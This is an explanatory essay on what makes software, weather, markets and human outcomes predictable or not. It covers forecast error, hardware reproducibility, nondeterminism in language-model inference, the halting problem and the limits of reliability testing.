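# Predictable and unpredictable domains: software, weather, markets and psychiatry

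## What makes a domain predictable

Predictability is how well someone can say in advance how a thing will turn out, and it varies widely between fields. A payroll program gives the same net pay for the same hours and tax code every time it runs. Meteorologists forecast tomorrow's temperature well and next month's badly. Investors mostly fail to foresee next month's share prices, and psychiatrists struggle to predict which patients will come to harm. Specialists have studied these limits mostly within their own fields, using different vocabularies, and people often treat four of the terms as near-synonyms although they mean quite different things.

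A process is *deterministic* if its present state and its inputs fix exactly one next state. It is *reproducible* if running it again with the same inputs gives the same output in practice. A program can be deterministic in theory without being reproducible. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) gives the example of hardware that fails intermittently with heat or humidity. An outcome is *predictable* if someone with stated information can forecast it, at a stated lead time (the gap between forecast and outcome), better than a simple baseline forecast such as the historical average. A process is *stochastic* if people describe it with probabilities, whether because it involves real chance or because they don't know the causes.

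The habit of treating "deterministic" and "predictable" as the same thing owes a lot to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and for which nothing would be uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes the two. Even if natural law fixes the world's whole future, no finite forecaster inside the world could have the computing power to work it out. Conversely, parts of a world with real chance in it could still be highly predictable. The entry concludes that, for human forecasters, the two ideas are "simply not logically connected at all".

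### Four cases

Payroll software is easy to predict. It multiplies hours by a rate, subtracts tax and pension contributions, and stops. Each statement changes the computer's memory in one defined way, and a clerk with the rules and the timesheet can work out the answer by hand beforehand. The program is deterministic, and it is reproducible as long as engineers control the compiler, libraries and hardware, which takes considerable effort.

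A pseudo-random number generator is just as deterministic. It is a program that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. A toy generator might start from 7 and, at each step, multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Everyone who starts from 7 gets 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 as the first five numbers. The toy is easy to predict because each output is also the next input. Generators meant for cryptography hide their internal state. Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) say in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, that nobody without the seed should be able to predict the next number, even if they know the earlier ones. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine trying a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.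 But anyone who has the seed and knows the algorithm can predict the entire stream.

Nobody can predict a single fair coin toss better than half the time, but the total number of heads in many tosses is easy to predict because the individual surprises mostly cancel out. The number of heads in a million tosses has an average of 500,000 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of only 500, so a forecast of between 499,000 and 501,000 will be right about 19 times in 20. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, had 48 people toss coins 350,757 times and counted 175,421 heads, which is 50.01%. They also found that a coin lands on the side it started from 50.8% of the time, so a person who sees the starting side has a small edge over one who doesn't. Physicists model the toss as a deterministic process, in which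 the apparent randomness comes from small differences in force and spin at the start.

Next month's return on a share is the awkward case. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, argues that prices have causes all the way down, and that the difficulty comes from causes that traders cannot see, cannot afford to observe, or have already acted on. His illustration is a return written as

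r(t+1) = σ(t) × ε(t+1),

where ε is a surprise that averages zero given everything known today and σ, the scale of the move, is something known today. The best forecast of the return is zero every month. Yet the forecaster knows whether to expect a calm month or a violent one. The piece is a conceptual essay with no new estimates, though the pattern it describes, faint average returns beside forecastable volatility, is an old finding in finance.

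### Predictability belongs to a question

Whether the stock market, the weather or people are predictable depends on the quantity being forecast, the lead time, the information the forecaster holds and the baseline used for comparison.

Whether a domain is predictable can depend on the quantity being forecast. Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, used machine-learning forecasts of share returns both to time the market, by varying how much of it to hold, and to pick shares, by buying those with the highest forecasts and betting against those with the lowest. They judged each strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. The strongest of the share-picking portfolios beat the market benchmarks even after a correction for error in the forecasts, but none of the market-timing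 portfolios significantly beat any benchmark. The same forecasts were of some use for ranking shares but of no demonstrable use for timing the market.

Lead time matters just as much. Today's observations help a great deal in forecasting tomorrow's temperature but very little in forecasting the temperature in 40 days. Similarly, Yan and Rahal (2024) write in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that how someone will vote at the next election is easier to forecast than how they will vote three elections on. Predicting whether a person will have a child is also a different problem from predicting when.

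Forecasts do not always get steadily worse with distance, however. *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) defines forecastability at each lead time as the largest improvement that any method could make over a baseline that ignores current information, and shows that it can fall and then rise again. A seasonal series might be worth modelling at 1 to 7 steps ahead and again at 11 to 13, with little to gain in between. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the forum writer niplav analysed human forecasts from two prediction sites and found that accuracy on a given question improved as its resolution date drew near. Comparing long-range questions with short-range ones showed no such pattern on one site and an unclear one on the other. One likely reason is that people ask different kinds of question about the far future.

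How predictable a roulette ball is depends on what the observer knows, as with the two people watching the coin. According to the Thinking Ahead Institute's *Limits to prediction in economics and elsewhere*, the physicist Doyne Farmer reasoned as a graduate student that the ball must obey the laws of motion, and he and his friends built a computer that fitted into a shoe to exploit this. The other gamblers at the table had no measurements, so they were in effect facing a different question.

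The baseline is the part of a claim about predictability that people most often leave out. In early spring, a forecast that it will be warmer in 40 days will usually be right. It beats a baseline of today's temperature but has no skill against the average for that calendar date.

In numbers, the usual tool is R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a forecast accounts for:

R² = 1 − (the forecast's total squared error ÷ the baseline's total squared error).

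A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the baseline, and negative scores are common. The baseline is usually the average outcome, but *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025), a study of daily US share returns, uses a constant forecast of zero, and *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) uses the average return over a preceding window of months.

The choice of baseline can affect R² more than the forecaster's skill does. Suppose a share returns 1% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Always forecasting 1% gives an average squared error of 25, and always forecasting zero gives 26, so the constant forecast of 1% has an R² of 3.8% against zero and 0% against the true average. But nobody knows the true average. If the baseline is instead the mean of the last twelve months, and each month is independent of the others, the baseline's error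 is about 27.1, and even a forecast of zero has an R² of 4%. These differences are large compared with the R² of as little as 1% that was enough to bring investors a meaningful gain in earlier work cited by Barendse and Cheng.

Yes-or-no outcomes need other measures. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If rain forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A doctor who gives every patient the clinic's base rate, the proportion of patients who have the outcome, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5, because the forecasts don't distinguish between patients.

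### Two parts of an error

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) followed up a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict how children in a long-running American study would turn out. One target was the child's self-reported grade average at 15, on a scale from 1 to 4. Entrants had 12,942 variables collected between birth and age 9, and 2,121 children with known grades to train on. The best R² on children held out of the training data was 0.19.

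To explain such a result, Lundberg and colleagues use a standard identity. Group together all the people who look identical in the data, and call the average outcome in each group *m*. No forecast based on those data can have a smaller expected squared error than *m*. Any forecast *f* then has an error in two parts:

average of (outcome − *f*)² = average of (outcome − *m*)² + average of (*f* − *m*)².

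The first part is irreducible uncertainty. The second is estimation error, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error and which results from not having found *m*.

Suppose that half the children with a certain record go on to average 2.0 and half 3.0. The best forecast is 2.5, which is always off by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. An algorithm that forecasts 2.7 is off by 0.7 for half the children and by 0.3 for the others, so its average squared error is (0.49 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.29. Of that, 0.25 is irreducible. The other 0.04 is estimation error, (2.7 − 2.5)², and is the most that a better algorithm could remove.

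If one more survey question splits these children into two equal groups, where 90% of the first will average 2.0 and 90% of the second will average 3.0, the irreducible part falls from 0.25 to 0.09, although nothing about the children has changed. Error is irreducible only relative to a given set of information. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) shows that, in general, more information improves the ideal forecast or leaves it unchanged. Real forecasts can get worse, because extra features also give forecasters more to learn from the same number of cases. In the scheme of Lundberg and colleagues, changing the features affects both parts of the error, whereas more training cases or a better algorithm can reduce only estimation error.

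Researchers disagree about how far better data could improve forecasts of human outcomes. Yan and Rahal are reluctant to call any human outcome unpredictable. They suggest that life trajectories may one day be trivial to forecast, and that nobody can know how close current methods are to the limit. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and came to expect that unpredictability will persist even with large datasets and complex algorithms. One boy, Charles, had a forecast GPA of 3.15 and reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the family dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered once his mother found out. The interviews revealed unmeasured factors that mattered in particular cases, but no short list of extra questions that would have improved the forecasts much. I find Lundberg and colleagues' position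 stronger for forecasts made years ahead, since no survey of a nine-year-old can record a move to the basement that happens years later. The irreducible part of the error is harder to quantify, because nobody observes *m* directly.

### Where the limits come from

*Limits to prediction* (Narayanan and Salganik, 2020), the notes for a Princeton course the two taught in computer science and sociology, lists hypotheses about why forecasts hit limits. They present the list as illustrative, and its items overlap, but it is still the most useful short catalogue of mechanisms. Sorting it by the two parts of the error makes it more useful.

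Several of the causes raise the irreducible part. In systems with *sensitive dependence on inputs*, such as weather, arbitrarily small differences in starting conditions grow with time, so any limit on the precision of measurement also limits the forecast. *Shocks* are events such as an accident or a lottery win that are unlikely to be in any dataset beforehand; Charles's basement was a small example. *Unobserved inputs* exist at the time but are not recorded. Landlords differ greatly in how readily they evict, so a dataset about tenants alone will forecast evictions poorly. Some inputs, like a plan in a criminal's head, cannot be observed at all. Narayanan and Salganik also list the *accumulation of advantage*, in which a book that sells a little better early on gets more attention and so sells better still. In the coin example, the total of a million tosses is predictable because no toss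 affects the next and the surprises cancel, but when early luck leads to later luck, the surprises add up.

Other causes make a domain hard to predict mainly by increasing estimation error. The notes call *too few cases* "the 8 billion problem", because complicated phenomena need many examples and there are only so many people to learn from. Rare outcomes make this shortage worse, which is one of the difficulties in psychiatry. *Drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome after the forecaster has learned it. For example, influenza models built on data from before 2020 may need revising because Covid changed how people respond to epidemics. Planetary motion does not drift in this way. An older column in Communications of the ACM, *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, attributes the success of physical models to recurrences that continue, and many failed forecasts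 to human decisions that break them.

A *poorly defined target* limits prediction before any forecasting starts. A ten-question mathematics test is a very noisy measure of ability, so anyone forecasting the score also has to forecast the noise. Longer tests help, though Narayanan and Salganik expect the gains to level off well short of perfect prediction. The same problem arises in medicine when the clinicians who supply the outcomes disagree about who has the condition.

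*Strategic behaviour* differs from the other factors because people in the system respond to the forecast itself. Traders who expect a price to rise buy now, so the price rises immediately instead of later. A side that sees an armed conflict coming has a reason to try to avoid it. A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts more likely. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A prediction that changes the outcome it is about is called a performative prediction.

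Payroll software avoids nearly everything on this list because of how it is built. Its makers decide which inputs it reads, store them exactly, and write the rule that connects them to the output, so there is no *m* to estimate.

### Forward and inverse tasks

Machine-learning researchers use "prediction" for any task in which a model supplies an unknown answer, including naming the animal in a photograph. Narayanan and Salganik use the word only for future events, and they offer a heuristic for why tasks that don't involve the future tend to be easier.

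In weather, the state at one moment produces the state at the next, plus some noise, so a forecaster who works forward through many steps accumulates the noise from all of them. A photograph of a cat also comes from a chain of steps. The species fixes a range of possible genes, the genes shape a body, and a camera turns the body into a flat image. A model that labels the photograph has to work back from the image to the species. Noise enters here too, but the answer already exists and has affected much of the image. Narayanan and Salganik call this an inverse problem. Their distinction is a reason for care in inferring one kind of success from the other, since a system that labels photographs very well has not thereby shown that it can forecast evictions. Psychiatry involves both kinds of task, since recognising that a patient is depressed today is an inverse problem and forecasting a relapse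 next year is a forward one.

The number generator is one clear exception to the heuristic. The seed affects every number in the stream, but working back from the output to the seed is an inverse problem that the NIST guide requires to be computationally infeasible. Narayanan and Salganik assume for their course that computing power is not a serious limit, which is reasonable for evictions and epidemics, but cryptographers depend on that limit.

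## How software is made reproducible, and where it fails to be

A payroll program behaves exactly the same way each time, although the parts of the computer it runs on vary. Voltages drift with temperature, wires pick up interference from nearby wires, and no two transistors are quite alike. Engineers remove this variation in several stages, each of which reduces speed or uses more energy, memory or chip area.

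### From noisy voltages to exact bits

*The Digital Abstraction* (MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, 2017) begins with a design that fails. The design represents the brightness of each point in a picture as a voltage between 0 and 1, and passes the picture through a chain of blocks that copy or invert the voltage. A block that should output 0.500 volts outputs 0.503. Later blocks cannot detect the error, because 0.503 volts is also a valid brightness. Such errors build up along the chain and blur the picture.

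Digital circuits use a voltage to represent only 0 or 1, which leaves room to tell an error from a signal. Designers set two thresholds and promise nothing about the circuit's behaviour in the forbidden zone between them, because a single threshold would require expensive components to reliably tell 0.499 volts from 0.501. They also hold each gate (a small circuit that computes, say, AND or NOT) to stricter limits on its output than on its input.

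Suppose a logic gate must treat any input below 0.3 volts as a 0, and must keep its own 0s below 0.1 volts. Interference can then add almost 0.2 volts between one gate and the next without causing an error, an allowance called the noise margin. If a gate that should pass on a 0 receives 0.28 volts, it outputs less than 0.1 volts, which removes the added noise. Khanna (2024), in *Regenerative Property*, a lecture at the University of Pennsylvania, uses this restoring step to explain how designers can connect gates in long chains despite noise and voltage drops.

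Gates also take time to respond, and signals arrive by different routes at different moments, so a circuit passes through wrong values before it settles. Designers therefore give the chip a clock. Registers, the circuits that hold the machine's state, change only when the clock ticks. According to a lecture transcript from MIT OpenCourseWare, the details of when signals change between ticks are largely unimportant, as long as the signals are steady around the tick. So designers make the interval between ticks longer than the slowest route through the gates takes. If that route takes 0.5 nanoseconds and a register needs another 0.05 of steady input, the clock can't run faster than about 1.8 GHz, even though signals on quicker routes arrive sooner.

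Stored bits need separate protection, because radiation or a weak memory cell can flip one long after a gate wrote it. Error-correcting codes protect them by adding redundant bits. The simplest code keeps three copies of each bit and takes the majority, so 010 is read as 0. Server memory typically uses fewer redundant bits, with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, which can correct any single flipped bit and detect any two.

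### Nominal determinism

Exact bits make single machine instructions repeatable. For whole programs, Ladkin and colleagues define a property they call nominal determinism, using the statement x ← x+1, which increases x by one. They add that every other variable keeps its value. If other variables might change in some unstated way, nobody could work out the state of memory afterwards. When every statement in a program has a rule of this kind, including the condition on other variables, the starting memory and the sequence of inputs determine a single sequence of states from beginning to end.

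Software on a real machine is reproducible only under demanding conditions, and an online shop breaks nearly all of them. Ladkin and colleagues' partial list requires hardware without intermittent faults, no race conditions between parts of the program, and no stored data, such as a database, carried over from earlier runs. Connected systems must also behave the same way on every run, which excludes even a clock, because its reading changes each time. Outside interruptions must not arrive out of step with the user's session.

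Engineers can often make a program deterministic again by treating more of what it depends on as input. If a payroll program takes last month's totals, the tax table and today's date as inputs, the same inputs give the same pay. To reproduce a run, though, engineers must have recorded all of them. A program that meets these conditions can still surprise the people who wrote it, but they can rerun it to see what happened.

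### Statements, threads and sums

Some failures of reproducibility come from the programming language itself. Ladkin and colleagues point out that the C standard leaves the effect of some legitimate statements to the compiler, the program that translates C into machine code. For example, C does not fix which function runs first in the expression f() + g(). Suppose x is 3, f adds 1 to x and returns the result, and g doubles x and returns the result. If f runs first, the sum is 4 + 8 = 12. If g runs first, it is 7 + 6 = 13. Programmers of high-reliability systems either keep to a subset of C in which the standard defines the effect of every statement, or document what their compiler does with the rest.

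Threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, can make the same program give different results from the same starting values. Suppose two threads each add 1 to the same variable x, which starts at 7. Each must read x, add 1 and write the result back. If one thread finishes before the other starts, x ends at 9. If both read 7 before either writes, x ends at 8. The order depends on what else the machine is doing, so the program may run correctly for months before it fails. Ladkin and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine in which race conditions of this kind killed patients.

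Programmers can make threads wait their turn, which slows the program. For simple sums they can also use an atomic add, which the hardware carries out in one indivisible step. This ensures that the total includes every thread's contribution, but the threads still add their contributions in no fixed order. The order doesn't affect a sum of whole numbers, but it can change a sum of floating-point numbers, the format computers use for most scientific arithmetic.

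A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, the exact total, which rounds to 1240. The common 64-bit format keeps about 16 digits, so the differences are usually tiny, but they don't go away. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals. Weather modellers see the same kind of difference when they move a model to another processor.

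### Tests that pass and fail on the same code

Time, network connections and other people's servers are inputs that a program's author doesn't control. Their effect is easiest to measure in continuous integration, the practice of automatically rebuilding and testing a program after every change. Developers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on the same code.

Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected about 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers had rerun 52,610 of them, not counting builds that had only been waiting for a maintainer's approval. In 35,634 (68%) of the rerun builds, a job failed in one run and succeeded in another with no change to the code. Developers rerun the builds they already suspect, so 68% is far above the rate for builds in general. These flaky builds make up 0.7% of all 4.9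 million, which is a minimum because developers never reran most of the others. Just over half of the projects had at least one flaky build.

Flaky tests accounted for 65% of these failures, and Ge and Zhang did not divide them by cause. Network trouble accounted for 15.8% and problems fetching other people's code for 6.3%. Interference between threads accounted for only 0.9%, although it probably caused some of the flaky tests too. Another 4.7% came from settings outside the project's recorded code. When Ge and Zhang examined 35 of those cases by hand, the most common cause was a breach of project rules, such as a missing label or approval on the proposed change. Such a build is deterministic, but its result changed because somebody added the label, which was one of its inputs, between the two runs.

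Rerunning is the usual remedy, but more than 10,000 of the flaky builds needed at least two reruns before the outcome changed, and some needed as many as 20. Finding the cause is harder. In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026), researchers searched more than 450,000 runs for flaky tests of whole applications and could attribute a cause to only 42% of those tests, even with the test's code and the log of the run. Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, estimates in *Taming Test Flakiness* that reruns forced by flaky tests waste over 150,000 hours of its developers' time a year.

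### Processors that compute wrongly without warning

The methods described so far depend on the chip doing its arithmetic correctly, but a small share of chips don't. Engineers call this silent data corruption, which Meta (2025) describes as hardware miscomputing without leaving detectable traces.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports, from records of Google's data centres, that about 5,000 chips per million proved defective after passing the factory's tests, against an industry expectation of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million corrupted data silently. Among processors already known to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 50 days. At these rates, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about ten that silently corrupt data, and together they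 would produce a wrong output about every five days.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 faulty graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) from ByteDance's clusters. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the company's defective devices, because many faults appear only with particular data. Error-correcting codes did not help, since they protect bits in memory and these chips made arithmetic errors. When engineers replayed the work that had raised the alarm, some GPUs went wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state on the same cluster. The first two showed a sudden jump in the model's error, the next two ran normally, and four of the remaining six showed a jump at different points. Software bugs usually recur at the same place, so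 the engineers came to suspect the hardware.

Mitra and colleagues attribute the faults to manufacturing defects, including some that show up early in a chip's working life. Zheng and colleagues found that 40% of their cases surfaced about a year after installation, and attributed those cases to wear. Both groups may be right about their own machines, and 23 GPUs is a small sample.

Running every calculation on two or three chips and comparing the answers would catch most such errors. Aircraft and other safety-critical systems often do something similar, but Mitra and colleagues think it takes too much energy, time and chip area for ordinary computers. ByteDance's engineers do it only after an alarm, feeding the same data to two halves of the cluster and looking for the first place where the results differ. This works only if working chips agree to the last bit, so the company had to remove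 every other source of variation by fixing random seeds and the order of additions.

Rare faults occur regularly in large AI training runs. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

### Language models at temperature zero

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a score to every possible token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. The software then usually draws the next token at random using those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. Engineers add this randomness to vary the text. It comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so anyone who fixes the seed can repeat the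 draws. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one.

Identical prompts can produce different text even at temperature zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from sampling, one that a fixed seed does not solve. The best-known measurement is in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

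The researchers showed that the order in which GPU threads finish mostly doesn't explain why a language model's output varies between runs, although this is a common explanation. Threads that finish in a different order can add floating-point numbers differently, but language models don't normally use the atomic adds that make this possible when generating text. When the researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

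A language model's output can depend on how many other people are using the server. To keep its GPUs busy, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The routines that add up long lists of numbers divide the work differently depending on the size of the batch. In a large batch, one processor core might add up a user's entire list, while in a small batch, two cores might each add up half and then combine their totals. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the last digits of the tokens' scores. Usually this makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher.

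The server is deterministic if the whole batch counts as its input. But each user supplies only one prompt and cannot see or repeat the others in the batch. The missing label in Ge and Zhang's builds poses the same difficulty.

When a language model chooses the highest-scoring token, it is also a little like reading a voltage with one dividing line and no forbidden zone. Nothing corrects a changed choice afterwards, because the chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server under load. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs diverged again almost at once.

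Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that they always add each list in the same order, whatever the batch size. With the new routines, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. On a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement. The researchers had not tried hard to make it fast. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described how the developers of SGLang, an open system for serving language models, had built on the same approach.

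Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% when every request used it. The loss was larger when only some requests needed determinism, because a single one slowed down its whole batch. With 11 requests running together, the server produced 931 tokens a second in ordinary mode and 415 when one of the 11 had to be deterministic.

Their alternative, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens the fast way. For each request that needs determinism, it then checks recent tokens by recomputing them in groups of a fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. It sends the user the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recomputed token, discards the tokens after it and continues from there. In the test with 11 requests, this gave 911 tokens a second. Gond and colleagues evaluated it on a single model of 8 billion parameters,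 small by current standards, so the slowdown for the largest models may differ. ByteDance, by contrast, reports that making training deterministic had no measurable effect on speed. One likely reason is that a training job uses batches of a fixed size, while a server has to handle whatever requests arrive.

The effect also occurs above temperature zero. As *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) explains, rounding differences shift the probabilities, so a random draw with a fixed seed can land on a different token if it falls close to the boundary between two. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that in thousands of texts requested from OpenAI's commercial service with fixed seeds, differences were rare and concentrated at a few positions, as one would expect if near-ties cause them.

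Even when batch size no longer affects the result, the type and number of GPUs still do. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this nondeterminism most pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps and so give an early rounding difference more text in which to spread.

Some researchers doubt that repeatability is always worth having. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against forcing models to be deterministic at all, and Gond and colleagues want determinism only for work such as evaluation, auditing and regression tests. The problem remains open for those uses. In November 2026 the introduction to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still described the same prompt giving different text when run alone and when run in a batch. The paper examines one remedy, extra training that widens the margin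 between the leading tokens so that a rounding difference is less likely to swap them.

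## Why deterministic programs still surprise their makers

A program that gives the same output on every run can still do something its makers never expected. Rerunning it shows what it does with one input, but its makers usually want to know what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. Mathematicians have proved that no single method can predict this for every program.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

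One of the simplest questions about a program is whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can correctly answer this for every program and input. In the usual modern version of his argument, one supposes that such a checker exists and uses it to build a program on which it fails.

Suppose H is a program meant to predict whether any program will halt on a given input. Another program, D, reads a program's text and runs H to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping for ever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's prediction is therefore wrong either way, even though D is deterministic.

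Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every yes-or-no question about a program's input-output behaviour whose answer is not the same for all programs. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program calculates payroll correctly. To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, an engineer could write a new program that runs P on x, throws away the result, and then calculates payroll by the correct rules. The new program gives correct payroll only if P halts on x. The payroll checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist either.

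The theorems rule out a method that works on all programs, but people can still analyse particular ones. A loop that runs once for each employee obviously stops, but other programs take longer to analyse. A short program that searches for a cube that is the sum of two cubes, a fourth power that is the sum of two fourth powers, and so on, halts only if Fermat's last theorem is false. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994, which showed that the program runs for ever.

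Engineers also work around the theorems. Some checkers can output "don't know" as a third answer. Some programming languages require every loop to fix its number of repetitions in advance, which guarantees that every program halts. Real computers also have finite memory, so a program that receives no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat. In principle that makes halting decidable on a real machine, but even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

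### Rule 30

A program's behavior can be hard to predict even when the program is tiny and its makers understand every line. Someone adding the numbers from 1 to a million can do it one by one, or can skip that work with the formula n(n + 1)/2. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, calls processes with no such shortcut *computationally irreducible*.

His best-known candidate is Rule 30, which works on a row of black and white cells. The colour of each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the cell above and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the new cell takes the colour of the left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell gives 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and continues without any visible pattern.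 Apart from tricks that save a modest factor, the quickest known way to find the centre cell a million rows down is to run the program, which means working out about half a trillion cells.

Rule 30 is conjectured to be irreducible, but nobody has proved it, and someone may yet find a shortcut. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling even a weaker question, whether finding the nth cell of the centre column always takes at least about n steps. Matthew Cook proved that a related rule, Rule 110, can imitate any computer program. The halting problem therefore applies to it, and no general method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour.

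Irreducibility concerns a program's exact outcome, and its large-scale pattern may be easier to predict. *Revealing order in the chaos* (Buchanan, 2005) describes how the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this on all 256 rules of this type. They grouped cells into "supercells", each of which might take the colour of the majority of its members, skipped some of the time steps, and looked for a simpler rule that reproduced the large-scale pattern. They found one for 240 of the rules, including Rule 110, but not for the other 16, which include Rule 30.

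### What testing can and cannot cover

Most programmers find out what their software does by testing it, but tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, far too many to try.

Bridge builders cannot test every load, but a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software lacks this continuity. Its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so a program's success on one input is little evidence that it will work on a similar one.

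In 2006, Joshua Bloch reported that the binary search he had written for Java's standard library had contained a bug for about nine years. The program finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining range, and it calculated the middle position as (low + high)/2. The variables were 32-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. In a list of more than about a billion entries, low + high could pass that limit and wrap round to a negative number. Tests on shorter lists would have missed the bug.

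### Fixed faults and unpredictable inputs

Tests cannot show that a program is always right, so safety engineers try to estimate how often it will fail. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that a program's errors arrive unpredictably because its inputs do. They agree with people who object to such estimates that a program is simply correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, the statement of what it should do. Unlike a valve, which wears out, a faulty line of code is faulty from the first day and gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same input.

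Ladkin and colleagues explain that a deterministic program succeeds on some inputs and fails on the rest, so its failure rate depends on how often its users enter the inputs that make it fail. Suppose a payroll program miscalculates whenever an employee changes tax code during a week of unpaid leave, and one payslip in 20,000 has this combination. A firm that issues 1,000 payslips a week will see the error about every 20 weeks, while a firm that never grants unpaid leave will never see this error.

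Treating a system as deterministic and therefore trustworthy can cause serious harm. According to Ladkin and colleagues, Britain's Post Office apparently believed for years that any postmaster who got a wrong result from its Horizon accounting system must be at fault. They say this belief contributed to what others have called the country's largest miscarriage of justice.

Suppose a program has run n times without failing, on inputs drawn independently from those it will meet in use. If its chance of failure per run is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean record a 5% chance satisfies

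(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this *rule of three*, a tester who sees n runs without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. After 3,000 such runs, that limit is about 1 in 1,000.

Testing safety-critical software to the reliability it needs can take impractically long. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli use a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. They calculate that the average wait for a single failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once.

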